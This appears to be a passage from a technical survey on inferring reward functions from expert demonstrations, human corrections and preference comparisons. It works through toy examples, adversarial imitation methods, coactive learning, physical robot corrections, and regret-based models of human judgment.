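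Continuous actions, as in the MuJoCo tasks, probably make expert and random behaviour even easier to tell apart. The log-ratio is therefore better read as the limit that training would approach than as an exact description of Metz and colleagues' reward models. Many rewards fit the data, and the one a model learns depends on the network and how long it trains.

### A small reward now or a larger one later

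The three-option task ends after one action, so an action's reward and its advantage differ only by a constant. In the following two-step task, the difference varies between actions. At the start, an agent can *grab*, which gives 4 points and ends the task, or *wait*, which gives nothing. After waiting, it can only *collect*, which gives 10 points and ends the task. There is no discounting.

The expert here follows a *maximum-entropy* policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Skalse and colleagues define it by replacing the usual action values with soft ones. The soft value of a state is

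$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta\, Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)},$$

which is slightly higher than the value of the best action when other actions come close to it. The policy's log-probabilities are then exactly β times the soft advantage:

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = \beta\,\big[Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)\big].$$

With β = 1, the soft action value is 10 for waiting and 4 for grabbing, so the expert waits 99.75 per cent of the time. The reference policy picks uniformly among the available actions. Suppose an engineer cuts the behaviour into one-step segments, with expert and reference segments starting equally often from each state, and sets the constant to zero.

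| Action | True reward | Soft value before | Soft value after | Soft advantage | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10.0025 | 10 | −0.0025 | 0.69 |
| Grab | 4 | 10.0025 | 0 | −6.0025 | −5.31 |
| Collect | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward is the soft advantage plus the log of the number of available actions. That log is 0.69 at the start and 0 after waiting. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward is 0.01. Waiting has the highest learned reward, although its true reward is 0, while collecting gets 0 because the expert has no other option at that point and so reveals no preference. Maximizing the learned reward still leads to the right behaviour. Waiting and then collecting totals 0.69 and grabbing gets −5.31, a difference of 6, which is the same as the difference in true reward.

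Writing out the advantage shows why. When each action leads to a known next state,

$$\hat r(s,a) = \beta\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s') - V_{\text{soft}}(s)\big] - \log \pi_R(a \mid s).$$

The expression in square brackets is the true reward after potential shaping, with the expert's soft value as the potential. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, and neither does multiplying by β. A uniform reference policy over a fixed number of actions adds the same constant to the reward at every step. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore match the true reward poorly even if the expert makes no mistakes. This is one possible explanation for the high scores in Humanoid.

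The added constant can still change which choice looks better when tasks vary in length. In this example, subtracting more than 6 points from every step would make grabbing look better than waiting, because the waiting route has two steps. How the engineer pairs the segments also matters. If the engineer compares each expert step only with a reference step from the same state, collecting is only ever compared with itself, so its learned reward could take any value, including one low enough to make waiting a bad choice.

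Longer segments change what the model learns. Without discounting, the values in the middle of a segment cancel in the sum, so for the same expert and a uniform reference policy

$$\hat G(\sigma) = \beta\,\big[G(\sigma) + V_{\text{soft}}(s_{\text{end}}) - V_{\text{soft}}(s_{\text{start}})\big] + \text{constant}$$

for segments of equal length. A demonstration thus gives the model the segment's return, plus the value of the position it ends in, minus the value of the position it started from. If the segment is a complete run from a fixed start, the end value is zero and the start value is constant, leaving only the return. In the example, true rewards of 0, 4 and 10 would then fit the labels perfectly, but so would any other rewards that give the waiting route a 6-point lead. Cutting the runs into single steps removes this freedom and rules out the true reward.

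### Experts who ignore their own randomness

The argument about shaping requires a maximum-entropy expert. A Boltzmann-rational expert instead chooses actions by their ordinary advantage, which assumes perfect behaviour from the next step onwards. The log of that policy contains an extra term, which is lower in states where several actions are nearly as good as the best. This term generally isn't potential shaping, and it can change which policy is best.

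Suppose a robot with a low battery can go east, where two identical chargers are each worth 10.2 points, or west, where one charger is worth 10 and a dead end is worth 0. East is better. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 goes east 55 per cent of the time, so it reaches each eastern charger in about 27 per cent of runs and the western charger in 45 per cent. With a uniform reference policy, the learned return is 0.59 for the western charger and only 0.10 for each eastern one, so an agent trained on this reward goes west.

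A maximum-entropy expert accounts for the second charger when it chooses a direction, and goes east 71 per cent of the time. The learned returns are 0.35 for each eastern charger and 0.15 for the western one, which preserves the true lead of 0.2. No single demonstration from either expert looks wrong. The reward learned from the Boltzmann-rational expert is wrong because it scores runs by how common they are, and when two alternatives are equally good, the runs are split between them and each is less common.

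### Adversarial imitation

Several well-known methods replace the fixed reference policy with the learner itself. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon train a classifier to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's. They then train the learner with a reward for steps that the classifier labels as the expert's, retrain the classifier on the learner's new behaviour, and repeat. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

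The log of the best classifier's odds is again a log ratio of expert to learner probabilities. But the classifier is given steps from whole runs, so the ratio also includes how often each policy reaches a state. In the waiting example, if the learner still acts at random, the rewards would be 0.40 for waiting, −5.60 for grabbing and 0.40 for collecting. The reward for collecting is now above 0 because the expert reaches that point about twice as often as the learner.

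As the learner improves, the ratio approaches 1 everywhere. Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier gives every step a 50 per cent chance of coming from the expert, so every step gets the same reward. Ho and Ermon explain this by showing that inverse reinforcement learning is the mathematical dual of the problem of making the learner visit every state and take every action as often as the expert does. In this dual, the reward falls for steps that the learner takes too often and rises for steps that it takes too rarely, so it depends on the learner's current behaviour as well as the expert's.

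A learner can still copy an expert despite this. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine control tasks with experts trained on the true reward. On the harder physics-based tasks, the learner almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, regardless of how few demonstrations it had. On the Humanoid task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while copying actions directly never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance.

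Reusing the classifier later as a reward is riskier. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) retrains its classifier throughout training because one trained only against the initial policy can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the learner from the expert. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the reward can rise without lasting gains in the accuracy of a language model's answers.

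### Separating the reward from the advantage

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to remove the learner from the formula. The best classifier gives a trajectory τ a probability of p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)) of being the expert's, where p and q are its probabilities under the expert and the learner. A program usually knows its own policy, so q needn't be learned. The team put its known value into the classifier and trained only the other part:

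$$D(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{\hat G(\tau)}}{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{\hat G(\tau)} + q(\tau)},$$

where Z is a learned constant. They write it with a cost, which is the negative of Ĝ. This classifier is at its best when e<sup>Ĝ(τ)</sup>/Z equals p(τ), whatever the learner does. The learned return is then the log-probability of the expert's trajectory, up to a constant. It equals the true return if the expert chooses trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their return. So the method removes the influence of the reference policy, but the expert's remains.

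*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) found that training on whole trajectories gave very noisy estimates and poor results. Its method, AIRL, applies the same classifier to single steps, replacing the trajectory term with e<sup>f(s,a)</sup> and q with π(a | s). At the optimum, f(s, a) = log π<sub>E</sub>(a | s), which is the soft advantage for a maximum-entropy expert with β = 1. The paper calls this reward heavily "entangled" because the value it gives each action depends on what the best policy would do in the training environment.

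To disentangle it, they split f into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The h terms have the form of potential shaping and can absorb the expert's value function, leaving the reward in g. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward and h the expert's value function, each up to a constant, if the expert is again a maximum-entropy one and three other conditions hold. Each action must have only one possible outcome in a given state, the true reward must depend only on the current state, and the states must be connected closely enough for the data to separate g from h.

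The experiment used small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where any action in one state earned a reward of 1. The version whose reward term g(s) depended only on the state recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped advantage instead. When the transitions between states changed, an agent trained on the advantage did only slightly better than a random policy.

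Restricting the reward to states can lower performance on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, with the environment unchanged, the state-only version scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811. This may be because the usual HalfCheetah reward penalizes effort, which depends on the action.

The waiting example also breaks the condition, because waiting and grabbing start from the same state but earn different rewards. A state-only model can still reproduce the expert's choices exactly by giving waiting and grabbing the same reward and assigning 6 points, instead of 10, to the state in which the agent collects. The 6 points are how much more the agent earns in total by waiting than by grabbing. An agent trained on this reward would also wait, but an engineer who read the numbers would conclude that grabbing earns nothing extra.

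## What a reward model learns from corrections

Unlike a demonstration, a correction comes with the behaviour the person wanted to replace. Suppose the delivery robot sets out to cross the rug, for a return of 1, and the owner sends it along the wall instead, for a return of 3. The dry route around the rug would have returned 5, but the owner may not have thought of it, or may find the wall easier to follow by remote control. What an engineer can infer about the owner's reward depends on how they interpret the owner's choice of the wall.

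### Three ways to interpret a correction

The engineer can assume that the owner chose the best behaviour available, the best behaviour close to the robot's attempt, or just a behaviour better than the attempt. In the table, G is the true return and E is the effort, in points, of changing the attempt into another behaviour.

| Assumption | What it implies if the person makes no errors | What it implies in the example |
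|---|---|---|
| Best available | G(correction) ≥ G(any behaviour from that state) | The wall route is at least as good as the dry route, which is false |
| Best nearby | G(correction) − E(correction) ≥ G(any behaviour) − E(that behaviour) | Steering onto the dry route would have taken at least 2 points more effort |
| Improvement | G(correction) > G(attempt) | The wall route is better than the rug route, which is true |

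If the engineer assumes that a correction is the best available behaviour, it can be treated as a demonstration that starts where the robot was. This assumption gives the engineer the most information, but it is wrong whenever the person settles for less than the best. The best-nearby assumption allows for people who don't want to push a heavy robot arm across a room. It also implies that the correction improves on the robot's attempt, because leaving the attempt alone takes no effort and so the improvement must at least make up for the effort of correcting it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a related idea, training a reward model to score a correction above nearby alternatives.

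The improvement assumption is the weakest, and it matches the usual training method, which uses the pairwise loss to rank the correction above the attempt. But a model trained this way also learns how often the expert and the learner produce each kind of behaviour, as a model trained on demonstrations does.

### Pairs that start in the same state

Suppose an expert replaces every attempt by the learner, starting from the same state s and without regard to what the learner did. Let p<sub>E</sub>(σ | s) and p<sub>L</sub>(σ | s) be the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce segment σ from that state. The derivation for demonstrations then applies to each starting state separately, and the learned return that fits the labels best is

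$$\hat G(\sigma)=\log p_E(\sigma\mid s)-\log p_L(\sigma\mid s)+c(s).$$

The learner's own policy has taken the place of the random one. The constant has also changed, because each starting state now has its own. If the model adds 100 points to everything that starts in s, both halves of every pair from s gain 100 points and no prediction changes. For corrections to single actions, the formula becomes

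$$\hat r(s,a)=\log \pi_E(a\mid s)-\log \pi_L(a\mid s)+c(s).$$

Suppose an agent can either grab 4 points now or wait and collect 10. The maximum-entropy expert waits 99.75 per cent of the time, so the log of its odds of waiting is 6, which equals the true difference in return between the two choices. The difference a reward model learns from corrections is 6 minus the log of the learner's own odds of waiting.

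| How often the learner waits | Learned reward for waiting minus learned reward for grabbing |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8.20 |
| 50 per cent | 6.00 |
| 90 per cent | 3.80 |
| 99.75 per cent, like the expert | 0 |
| 99.9 per cent | −0.91 |

The expert and the true reward are the same in every row. The reward model learns waiting's true lead over grabbing only if the learner acts at random. It overestimates the lead if the learner usually grabs and underestimates it if the learner has mostly learned to wait. Once the learner matches the expert, corrections no longer favour either action. A learner that waits more reliably than the expert gets corrected towards grabbing, because the expert's occasional mistaken grabs are more frequent than the learner's.

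An engineer who trains a new reward model on fresh corrections after each round of learning would therefore see the learned reward for waiting shrink, although waiting is as valuable as ever. Adversarial imitation has the same problem for the same reason. Keeping the old corrections changes the learned rewards but doesn't solve the problem. If half the pairs come from a learner that grabs 90 per cent of the time and half from one that waits 90 per cent of the time, the learned lead is 6, but only because the two learners, taken together, grab half the time and wait half the time.

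The constants can cause bigger errors than the ratio. As with demonstrations, same-state pairs leave the reward for collecting undetermined. If the learner waits 90 per cent of the time and the model happens to give collecting a reward below −3.80, an agent that maximises the sum of the learned rewards will grab instead of waiting. Correcting whole runs from the start avoids this, because the reward for collecting then counts towards the return of the run that waited.

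In a large task, a neural network that scores similar states alike constrains these constants. But the constraint depends on the network's design and training, because pairs from a single state contain no evidence about the constants.

### Keeping only true improvements

The log-ratio formula needs some pairs in which the expert does worse than the learner, because the model uses those pairs to learn how large the expert's advantage is. Metz and colleagues removed these pairs by keeping a simulated correction only if its return was higher than the original's.

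When applied to whole runs of the wait-or-grab task, this filter leaves only pairs in which the expert waited and the learner grabbed. The model correctly learns that waiting is better, but widening the gap between its predicted returns for the two runs always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing unless something else limits it. With a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the two squared returns, the gap settles at 3.9 points, and with a penalty a hundred times smaller, it settles at 7.8. These values would be the same whether collecting were worth 4.1 points or 1,000, because the filter checks only which run is better, not by how much.

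A reward model trained on the filtered pairs ranks three options worth 10, 9 and 0 in the right order. But if the three possible pairs are equally common, the model trained with the larger penalty puts a gap of 2.6 points between first and second and the same gap between second and third, when the true gaps are 1 and 9. An agent that can simply take the best option will still choose correctly. An agent choosing between a certain 9 and an even chance of 10 or 0 would value them almost equally, although the certain option is worth 4 points more on average.

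Error-free comparisons also don't determine the size of a single gap. But they can pair segments with different starting points, and fitting many such pairs with the same step rewards leaves the model less freedom.

The filter's decisions also depend on where the segment ends. In one-move segments, waiting earns 0 and grabbing earns 4, so the filter would discard every correction from grabbing to waiting and keep the rare ones in which the expert grabbed and the learner waited. The remaining labels would correctly show which move earns more within the segment, but they would favor the worse move for the whole task. Metz and colleagues' segments of up to 50 steps make this less likely, but their filter still discards a correction whose benefits come after the segment ends.

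### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proved that a learner can end up behaving well even if corrections show only that one behaviour is better than another. Their assumptions don't require the person to know the best behaviour. In coactive learning, a system repeatedly presents its best guess and the user returns something slightly better. In one of their examples, an online service recommends film A to someone who browses and then rents film B. The person evidently preferred B to A, but there may have been better films that they never came across.

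They measure the quality of the feedback by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. If y is what the system presents, ȳ the user's correction, y* the best option and U the user's utility (the true return, in the robot's case), feedback is *α-informative* when

$$U(\bar y)-U(y)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big[U(y^*)-U(y)\big]-\xi,$$

where α lies between 0 and 1 and the slack ξ allows for corrections that fall short. The owner who moves the robot from the rug to the wall gains 2 of a possible 4 points, so this correction satisfies the condition with α = 0.5 and no slack.

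Their basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, U(y) = w*·φ(y). It starts with all weights at zero, presents the option with the highest score under its current weights w, and after each correction updates

$$w \leftarrow w+\phi(\bar y)-\phi(y).$$

The proof compares two ways in which the weights grow. The system always presents the option that it scores highest, so the correction never scores higher under the current weights. Each update therefore points sideways or backwards relative to w, and after T rounds the length of w is at most 2R√T, where R is the greatest length of a feature vector. Meanwhile, each update raises the product w·w* by exactly the true improvement in that round. Since w·w* can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the improvements over all T rounds add up to at most 2R√T‖w*‖. So users cannot keep making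 large improvements for long. The α-informative condition turns this into a limit on the average regret, which is how far the presented options fall short of the best:

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}.$$

When R and ‖w*‖ are 1, α is 0.5 and there is no slack, the limit is 0.2 after 400 corrections and 0.1 after 1,600. In general, no algorithm can shrink this limit faster, even if the user always returns the best option. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) obtains the same rate for a robot with a human teacher by treating the update as a step that reduces a convex loss.

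The slack term doesn't shrink with more data unless the corrections get better. If they miss the condition by 0.1 on average, the bound stays above 0.2 however many corrections the user makes. The theorem limits how badly the system behaves but doesn't guarantee that w will approach w*. Doubling every weight wouldn't change any of the system's choices, so the algorithm doesn't need the gap sizes that filtered corrections don't reveal.

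Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour provides improvements of this kind, using recordings of 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and asked five assessors to judge relevance. The new list was better than the original for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. Most of the rest were ties in which the clicks hadn't changed the list. The clicks remained accurate for students who had unknowingly received the top ten results in reverse order, which suggests that people can improve on poor attempts as well as good ones.

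### Learning from a push

In 2013, Jain and colleagues applied coactive learning to robot arms. A user could move one point on the arm's path, and the robot updated its weights before the next attempt. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues presented a robot that learned during a task. Until then, robots had mostly treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so a person who dislikes the path has to keep pushing.

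*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the method in full. The robot has a list of features, such as how close a cup stays to the table, and scores a path ξ by θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) adds up the features along the path. Only the person knows the right weights θ.

The robot first plans the best path ξ<sub>r</sub> under its current weights. When the person pushes, it has to guess the whole path ξ<sub>h</sub> that the person had in mind, so it bends the plan through the new position and keeps the two ends fixed. If a path has eleven points and the person pushes the middle one down by 10 centimetres, its neighbours move down by 8, the next two by 6, and so on. The robot then models the person as choosing a good path that stays near the plan:

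$$P(\xi_h\mid \xi_r,\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h)-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2}}{\int e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)-\lambda\lVert\xi-\xi_r\rVert^2}\,d\xi}.$$

This is the best-nearby assumption with some random error, and λ sets the cost of effort. The denominator covers every path the person could have intended, which is too much to compute while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues approximate it by expanding around the robot's own plan, which leaves

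$$P(\xi_h\mid \xi_r,\theta)\approx e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h)-\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_r)-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2}.$$

All the alternatives have disappeared except the original plan. The robot looks for weights that put the intended path as far above the plan as possible, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights, and the solution is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big],$$

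where α is now a step size. This is the preference perceptron's update again. The model starts from the best-nearby assumption, but after the approximation the robot learns only that the person's path is better than its own. The step size and the number of pushes determine how large the weights become.

Suppose the planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for keeping the cup upright, and the robot's weights for these features are 0 and 0.5. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup, so the new path scores 0.5 and 0.8. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.3 and 0.4. The robot has learned to stay near the table, but also to put less weight on keeping the cup upright. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They propose updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, which would leave the second weight at 0.5.

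Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, which doesn't learn from pushes, learning reduced the force people used and the time they spent pushing, and it led to paths that scored better on the task's objective. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for impedance control, but they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable.

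In a second study, twelve people corrected a robot that had either one or two wrong weights. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. With two wrong weights, it also brought the final weights closer to the true ones. With one wrong weight, the robot kept the cup's angle closer to ideal but learned the distance to the table less well. The researchers chose the true weights and showed participants the path to aim for, so the studies measure how well people can convey a known goal, not how well a robot would learn their own preferences.

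The rule for bending the path also affects what the robot learns. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) compared spreading the change along the whole path with moving only the point the person touched. In a study with 26 students, spreading the change produced lower-cost paths, and participants thought the bent path matched their intention better. In simulated scenes crowded with objects, narrower changes worked better because a wide bend swept the arm past things the user hadn't meant to involve. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops the simplifying assumption that each push is separate evidence and learns from a series of connected pushes.

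### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

Choosing among known features fails if the person cares about something that isn't on the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A robot knows only about distance to the table, and a person turns its hand to keep a mug upright. The turn also changes the distance a little. The standard update treats that change as the purpose of the correction, and the arm starts to swing up and down.

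Their method checks whether the push was an efficient way to change the features that the robot knows about. For a push u, the robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have had the same effect on those features, and estimates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)},$$

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. If the squared size of the smallest push is 3, a push with a squared size of 4 gets an estimate thirteen times as high as one with a squared size of 16. A low estimate suggests that most of the force went into something the robot has no feature for. The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that its features can explain the push, so it learns almost nothing from a push that makes no sense to it.

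Twelve people each made single corrections to a robot arm, and the estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. Pushes meant to correct a feature outside the model still noticeably changed the features in it, so a robot using the standard update would have learned something false from them.

The check can fail when a known feature happens to change along with the unknown one. When Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to demonstrations, some people who were keeping a cup away from their bodies also kept it away from a laptop. The laptop was a known feature, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about avoiding it.

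### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, argue that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable as long as people can only move the robot. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. They propose that the person instead move objects in a virtual version of the room, while the robot replays the same motion, until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion hasn't changed, the moved object must be the reason for the correction.

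Moving the arm changes the behaviour while the scene stays fixed, so it produces the same-state pairs that the formula covers. Editing the scene keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the state. In principle, an edit therefore provides the comparison between different states that ordinary corrections lack, which would help determine the constants c(s).

The method learns a feature, such as closeness to the laptop, from *traces* that run from situations where the feature is strong to situations where it is weak. In one experiment, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the traces moved the arm, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop, the model that uses each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the true feature. Two models that had to learn these relations avoided too wide an area,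 and an earlier method that represents the scene in less detail could not connect the feature to the laptop.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves. They plan a study with users, but we don't yet know whether people would edit a scene so cleanly, since someone tidying a virtual table might also move the cup.

### What the timing of an intervention reveals

The formula for same-state pairs assumes that the expert replaces every attempt, but people step in only when they think they should. One model of this decision, proposed by Korkmaz and Bıyık in 2025, predicts that a person will intervene when the value of what they would do exceeds the value of what they expect the robot to do by more than a threshold. Behaviour that nobody corrects may therefore be tolerable but not the best. For example, an owner with a threshold of 3 points would stop the robot from taking the rug route,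 which falls 4 points short of the best route, but would let it follow the wall, which falls 2 points short.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested what a robot can learn from when a person intervenes. They trained a model to predict when people would step in, using features such as how directly the arm was heading for its goal. They then used the model to find which goal would make an intervention at that moment most likely. Adding the timing to the position and direction of a person's first movement helped infer the goal before the correction was finished. Timing made the estimate little more precise when it already included where the person had let go of the arm.

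People's opinion of the robot also affects when they intervene. In earlier work by the same group, people intervened sooner with robots that appeared more competent, and sometimes corrected them unnecessarily. A program that treats an early intervention as a sign of a serious error could therefore penalise a good robot because it appeared competent.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, later turned the periods before and after an intervention into preference pairs. They used 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. For the period after the intervention, they ranked the corrected movement above the robot's planned movement, either as a whole or point by point at 30 matching moments. For the period before, they tried two assumptions: that people's opinion of the robot falls steadily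 until they step in, or that it rises to a peak and then falls.

They trained a neural network on each set of pairs to score the robot's situation, then tested each network on two tasks. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. The error for this task measures the mismatch between the inferred distribution of goals and a narrow one centred on the true goal, and is zero for a perfect match. The second was to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. The table gives the errors from the stage when they chose their settings.

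| Preference pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Correction above plan, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Correction above plan, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady fall before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Rise to a peak, then a fall | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

Point-by-point pairs were best for inferring the goal. Ranking the correction as a whole uses the same movements but gives one pair per correction instead of 30, and its error was almost ten times as high. The pairs that assumed a steady fall were best for forecasting. Wang and Fitzgerald combined these two sets by training one network on each. On each test, the combination did about as well as the better of the two sets, and better than a version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's model that Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted to learn values. The combination's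 results also held up for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

These results don't show that the networks recovered people's true rewards, which nobody can observe. The training also used the true goals, adjusting each network until the preference pairs fitted the true goal better than other locations. A robot learning what someone wants wouldn't have that information. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't train a robot on the learned values, so it's still unknown whether such a robot would need fewer corrections.

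Still, the pairs from before the intervention compare successive states along the robot's path, a comparison that the corrected movement can't provide. If the assumption of a steady fall is roughly right, these pairs are evidence about which states are better than others. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, for example when a robot performs well until it suddenly drops something.

### Acceptable recoveries

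Wang and Fitzgerald also point out that a correction may be only an acceptable recovery, which the person prefers to what the robot was doing but would not have chosen from the start. Suppose the owner notices the delivery robot when it is already in the middle of the rug, turning in circles. The owner may steer it straight on to the desk, because the mud is on the rug and going back would spread it further.

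Suppose a delivery robot is circling on a rug and a correction steers it off. If an engineer treats the correction as a demonstration of a good delivery, the training data will include a robot driving across a rug as an example of good behavior. If the engineer instead ranks the correction above the circling, the label is correct, and the reward model learns to prefer leaving the rug to staying on it. But the correction and the circling both start on the rug, so comparing them gives no direct evidence that the robot should have avoided it. The engineer would need a correction that starts at the door, or the owner's judgement of two complete runs, to get that evidence.

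## Comparisons that also depend on a policy

Metz and colleagues' software labelled each comparison by adding up the true rewards in the two segments. A person watching two clips of a robot doesn't have these rewards and may judge something else, for example which robot is acting more sensibly. That judgment depends on what a sensible robot would do after the clip ends. If people judge this way, their idea of good behaviour shapes their comparisons as well as their demonstrations, and feedback from a reward is harder to distinguish from feedback from a policy than it was in the simulation.

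### Two models of what a judge compares

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual model of preference with a new one. The usual model, the Bradley–Terry formula, assumes that the judge compares the *partial return* G(σ) of each segment, which counts only the rewards inside that segment.

In the new model, the judge compares each segment's *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

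$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}.$$

A segment that contains only best actions has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to the total. If each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, the values in the middle of the segment cancel, which leaves

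$$-\text{regret}(\sigma) = G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

The judge gives credit for the rewards in the clip and for any improvement in the agent's position, as measured by V*. A reward model learns almost the same expression from a maximum-entropy expert's demonstrations, with the soft value in place of V*.

The two models disagree when an agent can grab 4 points now or wait and then collect 10.

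| One-step segment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Grab | 4 | 6 |
| Collect | 10 | 0 |

A judge who follows partial return prefers grabbing to waiting 98 per cent of the time, while one who follows regret prefers waiting 99.75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy expert with β = 1 chooses to wait exactly as often as the regret judge prefers it, so for single actions from the same state, the judge's answers give an engineer the same information as the expert's choices.

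The disagreement disappears if the judge sees complete runs. Waiting and collecting returns 10 with no regret, and grabbing returns 4 with a regret of 6, so the gap is 6 points under both models. In general, the models agree when both segments start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, and the outcome doesn't depend on chance. When it does, a judge who follows partial return will prefer buying a winning lottery ticket to not buying one, while a judge who follows regret will call the purchase a mistake even if the ticket wins.

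### How people judged a delivery game

Knox's team tested the models on a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers recruited people online, taught them these values as sums of money and had them drive the van. Each person then saw 40 to 50 pairs of short clips and chose one clip from each pair. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

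They measured how well each model predicted people's answers, using the same loss that trains reward models and scaling the rewards to fit each model. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model reached 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model fitted better, but much of what people did follows neither formula, since these losses mean that the partial-return model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only about 54 per cent and the regret model about 57 per cent.

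A second test, which doesn't depend on the exact formula, used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, which partial return alone can't explain.

The regret model also needed fewer preferences. With about 18 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with 180 or more, both always did. The partial-return model led to near-optimal driving only because the team had collected a second batch of pairs, in which one clip reached the end of the game early. Without those pairs, agents trained with that model did worse than a random policy.

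Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game to test whether people can be moved from one model to the other. When the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's answers shifted towards whichever number they saw. Training people to calculate one of the two also shifted their answers towards it within the same game. The effect of training in partial return carried over to a second game with a spaceship, but the effect of training in regret did not. The team suspect the calculation tired people out. They also note that regret training had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

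Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference.

These experiments had nine or ten people in each group, except the one with numbers on the screen, which had about 40. In the question experiment, the team discarded the answers of 33 of the 60 participants, mostly for poor understanding or inattention. All participants in both studies had learned the rewards and practised the game, so they had a fair idea of what good driving looked like. Someone judging an unfamiliar robot may have no such idea, and might focus more on what happens in the clip.

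### When a reward model mistakes regret for return

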